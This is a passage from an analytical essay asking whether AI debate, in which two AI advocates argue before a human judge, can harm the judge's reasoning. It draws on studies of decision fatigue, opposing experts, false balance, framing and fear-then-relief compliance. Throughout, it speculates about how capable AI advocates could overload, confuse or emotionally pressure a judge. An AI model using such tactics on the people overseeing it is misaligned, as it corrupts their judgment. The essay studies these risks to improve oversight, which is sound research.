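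People were also inconsistent on complex tasks, where about a third of their judgments changed when they saw the same two answers in the opposite order. Some people may have used order as a shortcut, or they may have found the answers hard to tell apart and chosen differently the second time. Feng and colleagues say that long answers strain human readers, but their easy and hard sets differed in how similar the answers were, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

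### The parole judges

The best-known evidence that judges tire comes from Israeli parole boards. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. The judges heard about 23 cases a day, at roughly six minutes each, with two food breaks dividing the day into three sessions. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The share fell nearly to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down, so they choose the easier option of leaving things as they are.

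Danziger and colleagues did not measure fatigue directly, and critics soon offered more ordinary explanations. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, recounts an objection by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, who had interviewed people involved in the hearings. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for lawyers, but Glöckner points out that they did not report whether it was still as steep.

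Glöckner's own objection is that the decline in favourable rulings before a break could come from how judges time their breaks. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. He simulated a judge who never tires but has a rough time limit for each session, and postpones a case until after the break if it looks too long to fit. With five minutes left, 12% of the cases heading for a favourable ruling were short enough to start, compared with 46% of the others. So the last rulings before a break were mostly refusals, and the postponed cases raised the approval rate at the start of the next session. The simulated decline was about as large as the real one.

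Glöckner's judge needs some idea of how long a case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that the judges knew nothing about a case in advance. Glöckner found that a decline could still appear without this foresight if each ruling was slightly correlated with the one before and the analysis dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done.

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), two of whose four members had worked on the original study, examined the same setting with new data in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. In 804 rulings, approvals fell from about 60% to about 30% within a session, a much gentler decline than in the original study. The researchers confirmed that prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer, and found that prisoners with one were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole. However, the decline remained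 when they weighted the data so that early and late prisoners had lawyers equally often, and when they dropped the last three cases. Glöckner's explanation predicts that judges hear longer cases at the start of a session, but the researchers found no sign of this.

The order of cases therefore probably affects parole decisions, though less than the famous figures suggest. It is still unclear why. Meier and colleagues list mood and hunger as possible causes alongside mental fatigue.

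Even if fatigue is the cause, the study provides little evidence about whether it damaged the judges' reasoning. Judges who refuse more requests lean more towards refusal, but they may be just as good at telling safe prisoners from risky ones. The extra refusals may have done real harm, since Meier and colleagues estimated that raising a prisoner's chance of parole by one percentage point lowered his chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points. But that harm would come from refusing parole, and wouldn't show that the judges had become less discerning. If tiredness affected the knee patient in the same way, he would lean towards putting off the operation, and the physiotherapy advocate would win more often.

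A debate judge also makes one ruling instead of 23. When Danziger and colleagues included both the number of earlier cases and the minutes elapsed in their analysis, only the number of cases predicted refusals. The two were closely correlated, so this is only weak evidence that a single long debate might tire a judge less than a morning of short cases.

### Ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues drew on ego depletion, a 1998 theory that self-control is a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Psychologists usually test this by giving people a task that does or doesn't demand self-control, then measuring how well they do on a second task.

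*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports a test of this effect in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. The estimated effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, so the true effect may be zero. Defenders of the theory objected that the tasks were unusual for depletion research.

Kathleen Vohs, who had co-written one of those criticisms, then led a larger test with tasks that experts in depletion had proposed. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) recruited 3,531 people at 36 laboratories. At 20 of them, participants crossed out the letter "e" in a text, following easier or harder instructions, and then worked on unsolvable puzzles until they gave up. At the other 16, they wrote a story with or without difficult restrictions, and then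 made estimates that required some reasoning.

The effect was 0.06 standard deviations and not statistically significant. At that size, a person who hasn't done the tiring task would beat one who has about 51.7% of the time, instead of 50%. This analysis left out 30% of the participants, for reasons such as using a phone or making too many errors. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. It also seemed larger among people who said they felt tired, but Vohs and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison as one of their main tests, so it is only suggestive.

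Perhaps the tasks were too short. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, used a demanding task that lasted 30 to 40 minutes, in which people had to look away from something that naturally draws the eye. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, this made people worse at holding back a response afterward, by 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations. If one tired and one fresher person were picked at random, the fresher one would do better about 59% of the time.

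A two-hour debate resembles this experiment more than it resembles crossing out letters. But *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) describes an online experiment that tested whether duration matters. Participants alternated between a task with many or few conflicting signals and a second task that measured the after-effects. If duration mattered, performance on the second task should have grown steadily worse in the demanding version, but the researchers found no evidence that it did. Holding back a response is also very different from weighing up two trials of knee surgery, so we can't infer even from Dang and colleagues' result how much worse the patient would choose.

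### Nurses and financial analysts

Studies of people at work avoid that problem but have others. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line who rate how urgently each caller needs care. Calls reach the nurses more or less at random, which rules out the kind of scheduling that complicated the parole study's results.

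Andersson and colleagues preregistered the predictions that tired nurses would give their usual rating more often and would rate cases as more urgent to be safe. The researchers compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with colleagues who had just started the afternoon shift, and compared ratings before and after breaks. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as they would be if it did.

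They also complain that earlier researchers could read fatigue into almost any pattern. Researchers have seen signs of fatigue both when doctors prescribe more antibiotics later in the day and when surgeons recommend fewer operations. If more and less treatment both count, a drift in either direction will look like confirmation.

None of this measures whether the nurses were right. Financial forecasts are more useful here because their accuracy can be checked later. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which analysts were less accurate, and relied more on shortcuts, when they issued many in a day. The review attributes this to fatigue, but it could equally be overload, since analysts who issue more forecasts in a day also have less time for each.

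Overload looks like a better explanation than exhaustion for damage in a debate, because it requires only a shortage of time and doesn't depend on a mental resource that runs out. The popular theory that each decision drains a little willpower, which food then restores, is weak. Still, approvals do seem to fall over a parole session, half an hour or more of demanding work may impair self-control, and people forecast less accurately on busy days.

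### Shorter speeches, breaks and rereading

If volume is the problem, the obvious remedy is for advocates to say less, but competition alone may not make them do so. Rötzel models a manager who orders reports from subordinates who gain by making them longer than necessary. The manager could turn to a rival subordinate, but has already spent time briefing the first and would have to start again, so overload can still occur. Advocates in a debate have different motives, but a judge who has listened for an hour may be just as reluctant to start again.

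A rule could limit how many claims each side makes, which competition doesn't do. If each side made only 12, as Hackenburg and colleagues' AI did at human speed and length, the patient could read and check all 24 in 36 minutes. Michael and colleagues' judges did better with two advocates than with one when each turn was tightly limited, so a second advocate need not overwhelm anyone if the speeches are short.

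But some errors take much longer to explain than to make. Suppose the physiotherapy advocate cites a trial in which people who started with physiotherapy did as well as people who had surgery straight away. The surgery advocate knows that many of the physiotherapy group later switched to surgery, so the trial compared early surgery with a mixture of treatments. The misleading claim fits in a line, but correcting it takes a paragraph, or several if the patient has never thought about what happens when people in a trial switch treatments. A strict limit therefore helps whichever side has the simpler story, even if that story is wrong.

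One compromise is to let the judge request more rounds of argument, with a deduction from the judge's score for each one. Under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, a judge who gives the right answer a 70% chance breaks even if another round raises that to about 72.5%. The judge can then spend time on the one difficult point and skip the rest. This relies on judges knowing when they have had enough, and Rötzel cites several studies in which people who were overconfident about how much information they could handle made worse decisions. Letting the judge ask narrow questions, instead of only requesting more rounds, may help. *GenAI literacy and perceived decision quality in e-commerce* proposes that shoppers who know how to ask AI such questions will feel less overloaded.

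Breaks are easy to arrange, and a tired judge will probably welcome one, but there is little evidence that they improve decisions. Parole approvals jumped after meals, but Glöckner's simulated judge, who never tired, showed the same jump. The Swedish nurses' ratings hardly differed before and after breaks. A break also does nothing about overload if the patient comes back to the same 74 claims, and by then he may have forgotten why the second trial mattered.

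Rereading deals with the forgetting. The patient can go back to the exchange about the young athletes and follow it at his own pace, which he couldn't do with a speech. But going through all 74 claims again would take another 37 minutes. A summary would save most of that time, but whoever writes it has to decide what to leave out. If each advocate writes one, the patient has to check both summaries as well.

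## Confusion and distrust of both sides

Even a judge with plenty of time can finish a debate undecided. If the knee patient spends a week studying the transcript and is still split fifty-fifty, the advocates may have harmed his judgment, or they may have shown him that the choice really is close.

### Three kinds of indecision

The patient's uncertainty is justified if he understands the arguments and they are evenly balanced. Perhaps the trials found that about as many people were running a year after physiotherapy as after surgery. He can explain both cases to his wife and tell her what would change his mind, such as a trial in people his own age. If he had been 80% sure that morning that surgery was the better choice, for no good reason, the debate has improved his judgment.

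The judge is confused if he no longer knows what the arguments show. For example, he might remember that somebody found a problem with a trial, but not whether that trial favoured surgery or physiotherapy. An advocate could also confuse him with an argument that contains a flaw nobody can locate.

A patient who distrusts both sides may have understood everything they said. But he has decided that either side can find a clinical trial to support anything, so he gives the best trial no more weight than the worst.

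All of these patients would say "fifty-fifty", but they would react differently to new evidence. Suppose well-run trials point to the better treatment 80% of the time and shoddy ones 55% of the time, and each patient reads a trial that favours surgery. A patient who can tell the two kinds apart should become 80% sure that surgery is better if the trial was well run, and 55% sure if it was shoddy. A patient who distrusts everything stays near 50% in both cases. A patient who can't tell which kind he has read should be about 68% sure in both cases, if the two kinds are equally common.

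Suppose the surgery advocate cites a well-run trial and the physiotherapy advocate cites a shoddy one. The patient who can tell the good trial from the bad one ends up 77% sure of surgery, while the confused patient and the distrustful one both stay at 50%. The last two have missed a chance to learn, but this isn't damage yet, because they would have been at 50% without the advocates.

Confusion or distrust does damage when it spreads to evidence the patient already had. Suppose his own doctor, who is right about knees like his 80% of the time, recommended surgery last week. If he now trusts her no more than he trusts the advocates and decides by tossing a coin, his accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

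A loss of confidence does not by itself show that a judge's reasoning was damaged, because being less sure can be the right response. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, cites an experiment that he published with Brenner and Tversky in 1996. People who saw both sides' arguments in a legal case were less confident in their predictions than people who saw only one side's, but their predictions were more accurate.

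### Opposing experts in court

Courts have relied on opposing experts for much the same reason that AI researchers want opposing debaters. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told trial judges to admit scientific evidence only if it was reliable and relevant. If a judge admitted some bad science anyway, the justices expected cross-examination, the judge's instructions and contradictory evidence, perhaps from an opposing expert, to limit its effect on the jury.

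Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera tested the effect of an opposing expert in an experiment published in 2008. Mock jurors read the transcript of a trial in which an expert testified for the defence. The researchers varied how sound the expert's research was and whether the prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard testimony, or an expert who addressed the methods behind the defence expert's research.

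Jurors convicted more often whenever the prosecution had an expert, whatever that expert talked about and however sound the defence expert's research was. If the justices were right, criticism of the methods should have hurt the defence expert more when the research was flawed. Levett and Kovera concluded that the opposing expert had made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony instead of alerting them to the flaws.

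Jurors' opinions of the experts are better evidence of distrust than the extra convictions, which a persuasive prosecution expert would also have produced. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera reviews three decades of this research and reports that opposing testimony led jurors to question whether other scientists accepted the research presented, and so to doubt both experts. Jurors may have reasoned that if two qualified people disagree, the science must be unsettled.

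*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports three more studies, which used a sexual harassment trial, research on how suggestible children are, and a murder trial. A traditional opposing expert again made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony. In the murder trial, Levett tried several improvements to the procedure but concluded only that they might have potential.

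These results suggest that rebuttal may not expose bad arguments, but they are weaker evidence that it damages judgment. Kovera's review also describes several studies in which jurors failed to notice missing control groups and other serious flaws in an expert's research. If jurors can't tell good research from bad when they hear one expert, a second expert can't make them much worse at telling them apart.

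The lawyers may be part of the problem. Kovera and her colleagues asked lawyers how they would respond to an expert whose study was either sound or flawed. Almost all (95%) said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, and the quality of the study made no difference. They also questioned the design of the best study as often as that of the flawed ones.

A juror can learn nothing from an attack that lawyers would make on any study, so it is sensible to give every attack the same weight. In that case, blanket distrust comes from advocates who attack everything, and more selective rebuttals might not cause it. But debates with assigned sides encourage indiscriminate attacks. If the best trial favours surgery, the physiotherapy advocate has to attack it anyway, and a very capable AI in that role will probably think of a plausible objection.

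According to the Association for Psychological Science review, jurors did judge the research better when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show each flaw and why it undermined the other expert's conclusions. Scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise the problem with a missing control group. Cross-examination didn't help when a study failed to measure what it was meant to, or when an expert relied on an unreliable psychological test.

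One possible explanation is that jurors benefit when they can see the flaw for themselves rather than take the critic's word for it. In the knee debate, the surgery advocate could draw a diagram of what happened to everyone in the physiotherapy trial, with an arrow for those who later switched to surgery. That would probably help jurors more than calling the trial unreliable, which the other advocate can say about any trial.

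A larger study is more encouraging about opposing experts. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults who were eligible for jury service a mock trial involving a fingerprint. In some versions, an expert for the defence answered the prosecution's fingerprint expert in one of three ways:

- by explaining the general risk of error when experts compare fingerprints;
- by testifying that the print from this case was too poor to compare;
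- by testifying that the print did not come from the defendant.

All three rebuttals significantly changed what people thought of the fingerprint evidence, and the two that offered new evidence about the print worked best. Other participants heard the fingerprint expert without a rebuttal, or heard no fingerprint evidence. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary from an American research centre for forensic science, adds that the public typically believes fingerprint experts are infallible. Some loss of trust in them may therefore have been an improvement.

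Mitchell and Garrett conclude that a rebuttal can neutralise fingerprint evidence. This helps jurors if the fingerprint expert was wrong, but deprives them of one of their best pieces of evidence if the expert was right. In that second case, the two experts would still cancel each other out, because the jurors are no worse off than if neither had testified, but the jurors would have done better to hear only the prosecution's expert.

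Mitchell and Garrett also found that the strength of the rebuttal varied with whether jurors worried more about convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty. Two experts who are evenly matched on average may therefore be unevenly matched for a particular juror, for reasons unrelated to whose fingerprint it was. This kind of variation caused damage in the noisy-push example.

### Balanced quotation in the news

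Journalists create a similar contest when they quote one expert on each side of a question. Critics call this false balance if nearly all experts agree. In Koehler's experiments, people saw exactly how many experts took each view, so they didn't have to guess from the quotations.

In some of the experiments, participants saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed or negative reviews, and then estimated its overall score out of 100 on a website that combines reviews. Five of the films had excellent scores and five had scores just below 50. One group saw only the counts, while another also saw an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, with each labelled as such. Koehler ran three versions of this experiment, with nearly 800 people in all.

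In every version, people who saw the opposing quotations distinguished less sharply between good films and mediocre ones than people who saw only the counts. If we pick one person from each group at random, the one who saw only the counts would do better about 58% of the time in the first version and 60% in the second. In the third version, where participants had to rate each quotation before estimating the film's score, this rose to 66%. The quotations apparently did more harm when people had to pay attention to them.

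The difference was modest. In the third version, people who saw the quotations gave the good films an average estimate of 84, compared with 89 from people who didn't, and both groups gave the mediocre films about 54. Hardly anyone would have chosen the wrong film to watch. Koehler also compared the estimates with the website's real scores. The quotations made the estimates significantly less accurate only in the first version, so the evidence that they reduce accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they make people worse at telling good films from mediocre ones.

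However, Koehler excluded people who were unusually poor at telling the good films from the mediocre ones, on the grounds that they weren't paying attention. This rule could also have excluded anyone the quotations had thoroughly confused.

These results look more like the noisy pushes than the averaging model, in which two opposing quotations would pull every estimate towards the middle of the scale. Koehler's measure of discrimination adjusts for how much of the scale each person uses, so it wouldn't have changed if the quotations had moved every estimate the same fraction of the way to the middle. The measure did change, so the quotations must have moved the estimates for some films more than others, probably because some excerpts were more striking.

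Koehler suggests several other explanations. People may not take into account that somebody chose a quotation because it was extreme. Seeing one expert on each side may make people think expert opinion is evenly split. Or the conflict may make them uncertain about everything, including the counts. He thinks it less likely that the quotations merely diluted the counts with useless information, because two typical quotations did not reduce discrimination in the same way. But the group that saw typical quotations scored between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either, so dilution remains possible.

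Another experiment, on economics, is closer to a debate because the experts agreed or disagreed with a specific claim. Koehler showed 393 people what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with a statement, disagreed with it or were uncertain. Some people saw a statement that most of the panel accepted, such as that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules (93% agreed, 2% disagreed). Others saw one that divided the panel, such as that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed, 36% disagreed).

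Adding one comment from each side made people think the economists agreed less about statements that most of the economists accepted, but had little effect on how much agreement people saw on statements that already divided them. People who saw the comments also distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of statement when Koehler asked whether the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Some of the opposition was quite mild. The economist who disagreed with a statement in favour of surge pricing for taxis called surge pricing "probably a good policy".

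The order of the comments sometimes mattered. People rated the idea of basing policy on the panel's views 3.25 out of 5 on average when the expert who agreed came first, and 2.87 when the expert who disagreed came first. Koehler found no such effect on perceived agreement, so this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the comments did not fully cancel each other out, even though both were brief and appeared on the same screen.

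Earlier studies of news stories had mixed results. Koehler describes several in which articles that presented arguments for and against the discredited link between vaccines and autism made readers think experts were less certain and disagreed more. But in another study, comments from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect. In another, conflicting articles increased uncertainty about one issue and reduced it about a second.

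Northwestern University (2022) reports that presenting both sides of climate change can lead people to doubt the scientific consensus, regardless of who gives the contrarian view. It also reports that a statement emphasising how widely experts agree reduced the weight people gave to climate change deniers. Koehler's participants had precise figures, but the quotations still affected them, so such statements probably reduce the problem without removing it.

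### Competing frames in politics

Political scientists have found more reassuring results with frames, which present an issue in a way that draws attention to one consideration. Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked people, for example, whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. They presented the rally as a matter of free speech, a threat to public safety, or both.

A single frame could draw people towards a position that did not fit their own principles. People who heard both frames were more likely to take the position that did fit. Someone who cares strongly about free speech might oppose the rally after hearing only about violence, but support it after hearing the other side too.

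The link between people's principles and their answers became stronger when they were given opposing frames. This is evidence against confusion, which should have weakened the link. It also shows more than a stable average opinion would, because an average can stay the same while individual opinions move in different directions.

Chong and Druckman (2007) found that the effect of opposing frames depends on how strong each one is. They first tested which arguments people found compelling, then asked people about a proposal to limit a city's growth. When two strong frames opposed each other, such as the argument that the limit would protect open space and the argument that it would raise housing costs, their effects roughly offset each other. When a strong frame opposed a weak one, opinion generally moved toward the strong one, even if people heard the weak one more often.

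Two very capable AIs could probably find a strong frame for either side of most questions, so this research predicts that the frames would often cancel out. But Chong and Druckman's strong frames were the ones people found persuasive, and a persuasive frame may not be true. If surgery is better for a dull statistical reason but the argument for physiotherapy includes a moving story, the patient might pick physiotherapy after hearing both sides.

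The experiment on driverless cars also found that competing frames cancelled each other out. So at least three lines of research on frames suggest that hearing both sides is harmless or helpful, which fits poorly with the studies of jurors and quotations.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what people could use to judge the two sides. Sniderman and Theriault's participants could compare each frame with their own principles, which they knew better than anyone else. They needed only a reminder of which principles were relevant, and the second frame provided it.

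Jurors can't easily tell whether one expert's criticism of another's study is fair, because most people don't know why a study needs a control group. When a visual demonstration gave them a way to check, the opposing expert helped. The debate judges in Michael and colleagues' study also did better with two advocates than with one, and they could check the arguments against verbatim quotations from the story.

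Koehler's participants had the opposite problem, because they already had better evidence than the speakers could give them. Once someone knows that 93% of economists agree with a statement and 2% disagree, a one-sentence quotation from each side adds almost nothing about how much economists agree, but it could still distract them.

If this is right, opposing advocates help a judge when they give him something he can check or remind him of something he already cares about, and do harm when they distract him from good evidence he already has. When he has neither good evidence nor any way to check theirs, he may distrust them both, which reduces his accuracy little because it was already low.

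One debate could have all of these effects on the knee patient. He knows better than either advocate how much he wants to run again and how much he dreads an operation, so hearing both sides may help him work out what he wants. But he can't tell whether a criticism of a trial's statistics is fair. And if he knows that nearly every surgeon and physiotherapist would recommend the same treatment for his injury, two hours of evenly matched argument may make him forget how unusual the other view is and leave him less sure which treatment would help.

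This explanation fits the results, but nobody designed these studies to test it, and the studies differ in many other ways. People gave opinions in the framing studies and verdicts in the jury studies, while Koehler asked people to estimate what experts thought. A proper test would give everyone the same two speeches and vary only what they already knew and what they could check.

### Damage, cancellation and compounding

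None of these experiments shows compounding. Showing it would require a question with a right answer and four groups of judges, who hear neither advocate, only the first, only the second, or both. The experiment would also have to measure how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones separately from how much they favor one side.

Koehler's experiments come closest to showing damage. People who saw opposing quotations were worse at telling good films from mediocre ones than a comparison group that saw the counts without any quotations. That is the right baseline, and it shows that the quotations did not cancel each other out. But no one saw just one quotation, and a single scathing review might have done more harm than the pair.

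Levett and Kovera's studies of opposing experts also suggest that the two sides don't cancel out, since jurors ended up doubting both experts. The studies don't show that jurors judged the case worse than they would have with no experts, and an invented trial has no true verdict to compare with the jurors' verdicts.

The evidence that opposing persuaders cancel each other out comes from Chong and Druckman's work on equally strong frames, the driverless-car study and, more tentatively, Mitchell and Garrett's work on rebuttal experts. In each case, the persuaders' effects cancelled in people's opinions or in how they saw the evidence, so the judges' reasoning could still have suffered. Sniderman and Theriault's results were better than cancellation in one respect, because adding a second frame brought people closer to their own principles than one frame did.

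The experiment by Brenner, Koehler and Tversky is the only direct evidence here against compounding, because people who saw both sides of a case made more accurate predictions than people who saw one. But its arguments came from ordinary legal cases, not from advocates trying to confuse anyone. Koehler's film experiment would need only two more groups to test for compounding, one that saw the best review and one that saw the worst.

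## Emotional pressure and raised susceptibility

One advocate can also change how strongly the judge responds to the other. Suppose the surgery advocate warns the knee patient that his knee could give way while he is crossing a road with his daughter. The physiotherapy advocate replies that this hardly ever happens to people who do their exercises. The patient is so relieved that he agrees to start the exercises on Monday and forgets to ask how many people in the physiotherapy trial needed surgery later. If nobody had frightened him, the same reassurance might have made little difference.

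In the additive model, the physiotherapy advocate's push is the same whether or not the surgery advocate has spoken. Suppose instead that the surgery advocate's alarm doubles that push, from 1 to 2, and that neither push adds noise. Patients then lean towards physiotherapy and choose the better treatment 73.9% of the time, the same as if they had heard only the physiotherapy advocate. If the alarm more than doubles the push, the two advocates together do more damage than one alone. If a coin flip decides who speaks first, half the patients lean each way, so overall they still choose each treatment half the time.

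Each advocate might also make the patient more responsive to the other. If both pushes double, their averages still cancel, but the variation between patients doubles too. With noisy pushes, this is the same as the earlier example, in which accuracy fell to 63.1%.

### Fear followed by relief

The main evidence that a swing of emotion makes people easier to influence comes from five experiments in Poland, four in the field and one in a laboratory. Dolinski and Nawrat (1998), in *"Fear-Then-Relief" Procedure for Producing Compliance*, studied people who had just had a fright that came to nothing. Some were jaywalkers who heard a police whistle, looked round and saw no police. Others were drivers who found an advertisement that looked like a parking ticket. When a stranger then asked them for a favour, such as filling in a questionnaire, they agreed more often than people who had not been frightened.

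*Two for the seesaw* (Dolinski, 2011) reviews a laboratory experiment that separated the effects of relief from those of fear. Some students expected mild electric shocks, and others expected to throw darts. While they waited, another student asked them to help an orphanage. Students who expected shocks were less willing to help than those who expected darts. A third group, who had expected shocks but had just learned that they would throw darts instead, was the most willing.

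Relieved people also seemed to think less about what they were agreeing to. When a collector asked jaywalkers for money and gave an empty reason, such as needing to collect as much as possible, those who had heard no whistle hardly ever gave. Those who had just been frightened by the whistle gave more often if they heard any reason at all, and they rarely asked what the money was for.

A follow-up, *Fear-then-relief, mindlessness, and cognitive deficits* (2002), tested this more directly. In one experiment, a blind man startled shoppers by grabbing them by the shoulder. Of those he then apologised to, 53% agreed to fill in a questionnaire, compared with 30% of shoppers he had left alone. But when he also asked how long it was until a certain time, which they had to work out, 30% agreed. In two other experiments, relieved people took longer to spot a face with a different expression and solved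 fewer sums than frightened or calm people. These last results are the most relevant to a judge, because sums, unlike favours, have right answers.

Dolinski's explanation is that fear makes people stop what they are doing and watch for danger. When the danger vanishes, they no longer need that response but haven't yet settled on another. For a short time they act out of habit, and most people habitually agree to small, polite requests.

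Dolinski, Dolinska and Bar-Tal (2017), in *Cognitive Structuring and Its Cognitive-Motivational Determinants as an Explanatory Framework*, suggest that people also comply because the emotional swing leaves them uncertain and saying yes settles at least one thing. They gave 60 of 120 students a brief scare about a lost wallet, then asked all 120 to help organise a university anniversary. The scare increased the number of hours offered only among students who strongly disliked ambiguity. Dislike of ambiguity made no statistically significant difference to the scare's effect on whether students agreed to help at all.

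If this effect is real, it would add to the variation in the noisy-push example, because a patient who hates uncertainty might eagerly accept the first reassuring answer while another is unmoved by the whole exchange.

### Emotion or surprise

In *Mindlessly Polite*, Kaczmarek and Steffens (2017) tried to reproduce the effect without frightening anyone. Participants in Germany took a five-question quiz that was either easy or hard. Some were then surprised to learn that the quiz paid only for wrong answers, so those who thought they had done well got little and those who thought they had failed got more. As participants walked to another room, a stranger asked them to sign a petition for students' right to choose which public transport to take to university, a right they already had.

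Of the people who had been surprised, 70% signed the petition, compared with 44% of the rest. In a second experiment the figures were 53% and 19%. Surprised people also remembered fewer details of the petition and of the person holding it, and many said later that they had only just realised what the petition meant. The direction of the surprise, from good news to bad or from bad to good, made no significant difference.

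The experiments were small, with 79 and 40 people in the analyses, and some results are significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Surprised people in the second experiment reported feeling much the same after the quiz as before it, though Kaczmarek and Steffens think they may have recovered while walking between rooms. The researchers suspect that the broken expectation matters, rather than the emotion, because people still puzzling over a surprise have less attention to spare.

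This would make the problem more common in debates and harder to prevent. A rule against emotional language would stop the advocates from describing the daughter at the roadside, but it would still let the physiotherapy advocate reveal that an implant company paid for the trial the patient had been relying on. Such disclosures should be allowed because rebuttal is meant to overturn false beliefs. However, if the patient is still absorbing the news when he hears the next claim, he may accept that claim too easily.

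Confusion may have a similar effect. Dolinski describes experiments by Davis and Knowles in which door-to-door sellers gave a price in an odd way, corrected it and called it a bargain. About twice as many people bought as when the sellers gave the price normally or left out the remark about a bargain. In a debate, one advocate could cause the confusion without meaning to. If the surgery advocate has just spent five minutes on confidence intervals, the patient may be unusually receptive when a rival tells him that the body heals itself.

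The size of the effect on a judge is hard to estimate. In the experiment with the blind man, agreement rose from 30% to 53%, a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations. If relief added 0.6 to the second advocate's push in the noiseless example, accuracy would fall from 84.1% to 80.0%. That four-point loss is smaller than the ten-point loss one advocate causes alone, so the damage would not compound. This estimate is rough at best, because doing a stranger a favour is very different from choosing a treatment.

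The people in these experiments also had no reason to concentrate, and the effect disappeared as soon as one simple question made them think. Debate judges should be less affected, because they have agreed to think and may have an hour to recover before giving a verdict. Those who have to decide straight after a dramatic exchange are probably most at risk.

### Good cop, bad cop

The idea for the Polish experiments came from interrogations in which one officer terrifies a suspect and a kinder officer then takes over. Dolinski repeats a Polish writer's account of Soviet prisoners who refused to confess to the first interrogator, then testified to the second against themselves and their closest friends. Dolinski adds that the kind officer usually also gives the suspect an argument, such as that admitting guilt is his only chance. In later experiments that Dolinski ran with Szczucka, people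 who heard an argument just after a fright had passed were even more likely to comply than people who heard only the request.

Negotiators use a milder version, in which one team member makes harsh demands and another seems reasonable. Brodt and Tuchinsky (2000), in *Working Together but in Opposition*, examined it as a tactic for negotiating teams. A later laboratory experiment, *The Good-Cop and Bad-Cop Negotiation Approach* (2020), found that a team's use of the tactic could affect both the two teams' combined gains and how they divided them.

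Two AI advocates differ from a good cop and a bad cop mainly in that the cops only appear to be opposed, as the title of Brodt and Tuchinsky's paper indicates. Both cops want the confession, so the bad cop doesn't mind if the suspect gives it to his colleague. An AI advocate for surgery, by contrast, loses if the patient is so grateful for the physiotherapy advocate's reassurance that he chooses physiotherapy. It gains nothing from raising a fear that its rival can easily dispel.

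The bad cop also leaves the room, which lets the suspect relax. The surgery advocate stays and can answer that the reassurance is false and the knee might give way, so the patient may never feel relieved. He would then be more like the students still expecting electric shocks, who were less willing to do what someone asked than students who had nothing to fear. Two advocates who keep frightening a patient might make him harder to persuade of anything, which would be bad for him if one of them was right.

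The comparison would fit better if the advocates shared some other goal. Suppose a private clinic runs both of them and makes money from either treatment. The surgery advocate could then frighten the patient about doing nothing, and the physiotherapy advocate could offer the gentler option.

### Campaigns in which both sides attack

Elections provide much evidence on what happens when rivals try to alarm the same audience and neither has much interest in calming it. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combined 294 findings from 111 studies that compared negative advertisements or campaigns with positive, neutral or less negative ones.

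They found no reliable evidence that attacks win votes. Attacks lowered people's opinion of the target by 0.14 standard deviations and of the attacker by 0.21, and across 43 findings on voting the average effect was close to zero. The average effect on turnout, across 57 findings, was also about zero, although a well-known 1994 study had estimated that negative campaigning cut turnout by 5%.

Negative campaigns did, however, lower trust in government by 0.07 standard deviations and people's sense that they could influence politics by 0.04. These effects are tiny. A randomly chosen person who had seen a less negative campaign would be more trusting than one who had seen a more negative campaign about 52% of the time.

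Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* reports that studies since 2007 have generally confirmed that attacking doesn't help the attacker, and that negative campaigns increase hostility towards members of the other party. The lab also reports that campaigners still spent 69% of the $2.1 billion in political advertising for the 2022 midterm elections on attacks.

Taken literally, this is harm with no net advantage to either side, and it is the closest real-world parallel to the worry about two AI advocates. But lower trust isn't the same as worse judgment. If an advertisement truthfully reveals that a minister took bribes, voters should trust the government less. Negative campaigns also increased what people knew about the campaign by 0.07 standard deviations, as much as they reduced trust. The analysis gives no evidence that voters became worse at choosing the candidate who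 would serve them best, and there is no agreed right choice to check their votes against.

The analysis also doesn't show that two attackers do more harm than one, because the studies compared campaigns by how negative they were, not by how many candidates were attacking. Lau and colleagues did find that trust fell further when people saw a greater number of negative advertisements. A second attacker could therefore add to the harm, but the first attacker might have done just as much by running the same advertisement twice.

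### Warnings from an opponent

A second advocate could also make the judge less susceptible to emotional pressure. When the surgery advocate brings up the patient's daughter, the physiotherapy advocate can point out that its opponent mentioned her right after a weak statistic. The patient might then discount the fear this raised and be more careful the next time someone mentions her.

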